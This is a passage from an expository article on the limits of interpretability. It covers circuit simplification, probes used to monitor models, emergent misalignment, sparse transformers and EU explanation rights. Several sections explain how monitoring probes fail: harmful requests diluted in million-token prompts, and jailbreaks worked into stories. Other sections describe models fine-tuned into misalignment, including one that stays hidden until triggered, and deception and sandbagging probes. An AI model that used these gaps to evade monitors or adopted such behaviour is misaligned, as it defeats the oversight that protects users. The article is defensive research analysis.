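The strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which may be enough for easy sequences. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a similar loss in a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When the researchers kept two directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

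A simplified network can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend to only one earlier bracket, the network did slightly better than the original on the deepest sequences, so someone studying the simplified version would have overestimated the original's performance on them.

They found similar gaps in larger networks that had learned to complete Java code. One attention head, which is one of several units in an attention block that move information separately, appeared to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying this head preserved 75% of the network's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. More deeply nested Java caused no noticeable gap. These networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the gaps could be quite different in size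 in a large language model.

### Probes under changed conditions

Companies already use probes to monitor large models, so failures on new inputs have practical consequences. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts hid an attack request among up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

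| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

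Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If a request of 100 tokens has an average score of 10, adding 900,000 tokens that score zero reduces the average to about 0.001. Using the maximum score avoids this, but it makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because any one of their many tokens could score high. Including long prompts in training also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

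Solving the problem of length didn't solve the others. The ten-token probe, which the researchers selected for further work, missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks but 42% of those that another model had worked into a story.

Probes for intentions and truth also get worse on unfamiliar data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes to detect the intent behind prompts, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. On the left-out datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, the best probe's average AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked the two wrongly about one time in 12, compared with one in 500 on familiar data.

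A probe can even be systematically wrong on inputs unlike its training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements was nearly perfect on similar ones, but in some early layers it classified negated statements backwards, so it would label "Paris is not in Spain" as false. In middle layers it handled negation well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other true and false statements, which is worse than guessing. Training on all the kinds together gave good results on every dataset. This shows that the network's activity contained a direction that worked on all of them, but the narrow training data had led the first probe to a different one.

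Probes can keep working after some changes to their inputs. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), medical truth probes mostly kept working when the formality of the language changed, but failed on negation and on a different collection of questions. In *Rift* (2026), lie detectors trained on geography, science or history transferred perfectly to the other two subjects, but the test used only 12 facts per subject, and the paper warns that the detectors may have learned the surface structure of the answers. A survey in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging.

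### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other finished models, which means they trained them further, on a smaller dataset of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

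No generalisation bound predicted the surprising answers. A bound on these models would cover new programming requests from the same source, but those answers were to questions about other subjects.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but did not find it consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced it in four model families, using secure code as a control. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

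Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for a cause of the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary items and ranked the items by how much more active they became after fine-tuning. They tried steering the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

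They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened the characters who would give such answers and who also behave badly in other ways. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with one of them raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62%.

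Wang and colleagues found this explanation after the misbehaviour had been discovered, and they acknowledge that they already knew what to look for and had prompts that produced it. Once identified, though, the toxic persona item gave some early warning. When they mixed good and bad examples, the item became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A rise in the item's activity suggested a risk, but it did not show how much bad data would cause harm.

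In another after-the-fact study, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the effect to particular attention heads. They fine-tuned one small model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked 368 heads in each version by how strongly they pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three versions. Restoring the original output of the top five heads cut misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical version, 51% to 13% in the financial version and 42% to 11% in the sports version. Random sets of heads in the same layers had little or no effect. But the final test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of bad advice.

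### Predictions made before training

A mechanism shared by several kinds of bad advice may not extend to insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the "misalignment directions" of models fine-tuned on different data. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04). Without intervention, the medical model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Subtracting its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while subtracting the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

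Li, Dai and colleagues also tried to predict where misalignment would appear, using only the model's activity before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the model's activity and its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. The same correlation was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

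This is the best evidence so far that internal activity can predict the effect, but the correlation makes it look stronger than it is. The researchers averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best, although many others also worked. When they reworded prompts or added random tokens to the end, distance no longer reliably predicted the changes in harmfulness. They had to fit a new direction using the fine-tuned models' answers, and its correlations were between 0.33 and 0.75.

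Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores from activity before fine-tuning. They also needed scores from fine-tuned models to build their formula. Both methods predict which questions will produce the effect in models already known to show it, so neither would have predicted the effect before Betley's team found it.

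### Mechanisms as grounds for extrapolation

Testing behaviour alone can also give false reassurance. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But with added instructions that resembled its earlier programming data, it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions. Repeating the standard test thousands of times would have made people more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model was aligned.

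Someone who knows how a system works can sometimes predict such failures. Anyone who knew that DeepMind's simplest probe averaged its scores could have predicted that it would miss a short attack in a very long prompt. That prediction is easy because the probe has one simple rule that people wrote.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence about mechanisms that training produced. Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then split the model's activity into 100 components, and a language model described each one and judged whether it would matter outside role-play. A new probe that used only the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading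 dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

The judging model had seen no examples from the new datasets, so its descriptions helped with extrapolation. But Yoo and Skapars studied only one model and one training dataset, and did not check whether the model itself uses the components as described. Their result also conflicts with Smith and colleagues' finding that probes built from a few sparse autoencoder items did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts.

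These studies don't show whether looking inside a model works better than studying its behaviour. A fair test would give two groups the same familiar examples, let only one group examine the model's internals, and score both groups' predictions of how the model behaves on new kinds of input. In the emergent misalignment experiments, someone who had only read the prompts might also have guessed that training on bad advice would most affect the model's responses to requests for advice.

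Understanding a mechanism is most useful when it helps people decide what to test. For example, if a monitor misses an attack only when two detectors both miss it, people can test each detector separately and multiply the failure rates, as in the Alignment Research Center's example of an event with three conditions. This takes far fewer tests, but it works only if the detectors fail independently. If both detectors average their scores over the whole prompt, a long prompt could defeat them together, and tests on short prompts wouldn't reveal this.

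## How the limits shape the design of interpretability tools

People who build interpretability tools can design them to work within these limits, mostly by making narrower claims and stating the conditions under which each claim holds.

### Stating how complicated the model can be

An explanation of one decision supports firm conclusions about other inputs only if the user knows some limit on the model's complexity. A tool should therefore state such a limit with the explanation, and the most direct way to get one is to build it into the network. Günther and colleagues cite Serrurier and colleagues, who trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does and argue that this makes them easier to explain. But such a network can't react sharply to a small change in its input, even when it should.

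The limit doesn't have to cover the whole model. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is also informative if it is known to be stable around the input, so a tool could certify a small region around one applicant. Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits have a similar local guarantee, though only for small networks.

Explanations of even a simple model can be uninformative when some inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a bank records both annual income and monthly salary, and the first is always twelve times the second. To calculate SHAP scores, a program also runs the model on impossible applicants, such as someone with €60,000 a year and €1,000 a month. Changing the model's answers for these applicants can change the scores without changing its answer for any real applicant. In an example of this kind, Günther and colleagues prove that the scores rule out nothing about the model's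 answers in real cases. The bank can avoid the problem by treating the two fields as one.

### Narrow questions and rival explanations

Searching for explanations is hard in general, so a tool should answer a narrow question about a stated set of inputs. But narrowing the question also leaves more competing explanations that the tool can't rule out, like the two circuits in the XOR network.

One way to handle this conflict is to restrict the inputs but run a variety of experiments on them. Competing explanations that contradict each other only outside the stated inputs are not a problem, because the tool's results are not meant to apply there. If explanations contradict each other within that range, the tool should report all of them, along with how much its results vary between samples.

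According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, tests against random networks need not take much computation, even for large models. Researchers can rotate the activity at one layer in a random direction, randomise one block's weights or shuffle the labels they give to a probe, all without training a new network. Several of these checks take no more than one run of the network. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, while shuffling a probe's labels tests whether the probe could have fitted any labels.

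Researchers can still pick a question that suits their favourite explanation, but such reporting lets readers see that they did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Transformers with very few weights

A larger change is to train networks so that there is less to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

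They then set 20 narrow tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code about equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a single neuron or another channel of activity. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.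 Deleting just the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict mistakes. The model has to write one closing bracket after a simple list and two after a nested one. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high. But two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens and only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and would mistake a simple list for a nested one if it followed a comment full of unmatched brackets. The model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

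The explanation predicted failures on unusual inputs, which is good evidence for it. A stricter test would require researchers to publish, before running the model, the list length at which it should fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this practice, called pre-registration, which psychologists adopted after finding that many published results in their field were false positives.

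Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and that these models are unlikely ever to match leading ones. Their circuits also become more tangled as tasks get harder. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the harder bracket task. Finding the smallest circuit is also hard, and the search program often kept unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand.

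*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. However, it also reports that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Sparse models might also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the wrong mark. The effect was weaker in a second trial on a different task.

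### A language model with labelled concepts

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, aimed for a less complete kind of interpretability in a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

Just before the output, a "concept module" splits the network's activity h into

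h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of labelled concepts, each a fixed direction multiplied by how active that concept is. The second part, u, is a similar sum of unlabelled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. If W_y is the list of output weights for the word y, then

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the concept "baking" has an activity of 0.8, and each unit of activity adds 2.5 to the score of "flour". The concept then contributes 2.0, so deleting it at this step would lower the score by exactly 2.0. Madsen and colleagues require any faithful explanation to predict the effect of a change in this way, before anyone tests it. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each token.

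The labels had to exist before training, so a language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. Another model then marked which concepts appeared in each of about 11 billion training passages. In a small study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept. Machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

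Users can ask for three kinds of attribution for any passage the model writes:

- Concept attribution adds up each concept's contributions across the passage. The sums are exact.
- Input attribution uses Integrated Gradients, with a masked token as the reference input. The model saw many masked tokens in training, so the reference is familiar. But the method also passes through blends of the mask and the real word, which training did not include. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem should still apply too, so the scores can't reliably show whether a small change would raise or lower the output.
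- Training data attribution finds similar passages in the training data. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages caused the output. The search also relies on a different model's measure of similarity, which a small network translates into.

The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
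|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base version trails the average of the other models by about 6 percentage points, and the instruction-tuned version by about 12. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation and on different data, so these gaps don't measure how much the concept module reduces performance.

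Smaller experiments address that question better. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of computation, and concluded that it reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. This evidence is only suggestive, because the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but 4% of Steerling, and so handicaps the smallest models most. As the researchers acknowledge, this makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is.

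### What the labels leave out

According to Madsen and colleagues' measure, concepts account for about 89% of the instruction-tuned model's predictions. This figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it would be 89% even if the labelled concepts contributed only 1.0 to a score, the unlabelled ones 7.9 and the remainder 1.1. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the figure to 100%, but the researchers kept the remainder because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

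A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose activity also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of editing the concept, but the name would mislead people about why. Early in training, the researchers often replaced the model's predictions with the correct labels, which discourages encoding extra information in the concepts. They later phased this out, so the pressure to encode it could return.

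The exact sums describe only the last step. When the researchers added a concept's direction in earlier layers to try to make the pretrained model write about that concept, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Further training made the model respond better to these additions.

The theorems about short explanations therefore still apply to Steerling. Suppose it had memorised many telephone numbers. A "telephone number" concept could explain why it writes digits, but its choice of 7 over 3 would have to come from small differences in activity, from unlabelled concepts or from the remainder. A short explanation would leave out this information, and someone would still have to interpret the values that contain it. The design does help with non-uniqueness, because explanations of separately trained models' outputs would at least use the same list of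 concepts.

Weight-sparse models have the opposite weakness. Researchers can follow the computation through every layer, but they have to decide what the signals mean. Gao and colleagues call one signal in the bracket circuit "nesting depth", although it is an average that falls as the text gets longer. This can make the model fail on long lists, which someone who trusted the name without studying the connections would not expect.

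*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues that a single layer of readable concepts isn't enough for a language model, because it shows only one stage of a long computation. Yang proposes several readable checkpoints instead. For example, a customer-service system might have to state a refund amount in a fixed field, so that someone could stop the payment before it goes out. Yang's claim that post-hoc tools can't audit a computation before it produces an output seems too strong, since a probe can flag a harmful request before the model replies. Existing systems of the kind Yang favours mostly handle one narrow task each.

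### Research agents

Automation helps most with labour. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they studied closely. At that rate, 100,000 circuits would take one person about 400 working years. AI agents can run experiments on many circuits in parallel, and simpler circuits should be easier for them to study.

The tests that Tigges and colleagues ran on their agents' neuron descriptions help guard against descriptions that merely sound good. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which also had most of the influence on the rest of the network. They are less useful for understanding what the many weak activations do together.

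Agents don't make the hardest searches easy. An agent that stops at the first explanation to pass its tests can miss a competing explanation. Some of its many attempts may also pass by luck, so researchers should record every attempt and test the final explanation on inputs the agent had no access to.

Using one model to judge another's work is also risky because both may miss the same errors. Comparing some of the judge's ratings with people's is a partial check. When Madsen and colleagues did this for their concept tags, the ratings were correlated, and the model's were stricter by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

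### Legal duties to explain a decision

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

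Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A lender therefore has to check the date for each duty.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that an adequate explanation might tell the person how far changes in their personal data would have led to a different result.

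A tool can provide an answer of that kind without describing the network's internal mechanisms, but it can't establish everything Article 86 asks for. A model's weights don't show whether a loan officer followed the model's score or overruled it, so the bank has to keep a record of what the officer did.

The organisation that must explain a model usually also chooses the explanation method. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that different methods often disagree, and that a company can build a model whose explanations always look harmless. It is therefore safer to certify a claim that a regulator can check by rerunning the same model.

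### A tool for a loan model

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns €40,000 a year. The bank could specify a tool for her case as follows:

- Query: which higher incomes would the model approve if her other details stayed the same?
- Input range: incomes from €40,000 to €60,000 in steps of €100. The bank rounds incomes to the nearest €100 before the model sees them, and the tool updates her monthly salary to match.
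- Method: run the model on all 201 inputs.

Suppose the model rejects the applicant at every income up to €44,900 and approves her at every income from €45,000. The bank can report this however complex the model is, because the tool has checked every case the answer covers. Checking each income with 101 possible levels of debt would still take only 20,301 runs. But ten details with 200 values each have about 10²³ combinations, so the query can vary only a few details. If the bank used an inherently interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, it might be able to read the answer from the model's formula.

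It is harder to say whether income was a main factor in the decision. The tool could take each of the applicant's details separately, replace it with the value from each of 1,000 past applicants, and count how often the decision changes. For example, replacing income might change the decision 620 times, while replacing any other detail changes it no more than 200 times.

Income might stand out only because it varies more than the other details. To test this, the bank trains 99 copies of the model on data with the repayment records shuffled among applicants, then applies the tool to each copy for the same applicant. If income changes the decision at least 620 times in only two of the copies, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so the spread of incomes alone is unlikely to explain the result.

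A tool that changes one detail at a time can miss effects that depend on two details together, such as savings that matter only for people who don't rent. Twenty details make 190 pairs, so the tool could test them all or report that it hasn't.

Before using the tool, the bank should also register a prediction. For example, it could predict that, for each of 300 randomly chosen rejected applicants, the tool will rank the same detail highest when it draws its replacement values from a different 1,000 people. If the prediction holds every time, the bank can be 95% confident that the prediction fails for fewer than about 1% of such applicants.

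The bank could then truthfully tell the applicant that this version of the model would have approved her at any income from €45,000 to €60,000, with her other details unchanged. It could add that, among the details it changed one at a time, income affected the decision most often. It could not claim that earning more would make her likelier to repay, or that another applicant would need the same income. It also could not promise her a loan next year, because it will have to run the tool again if it retrains the model.
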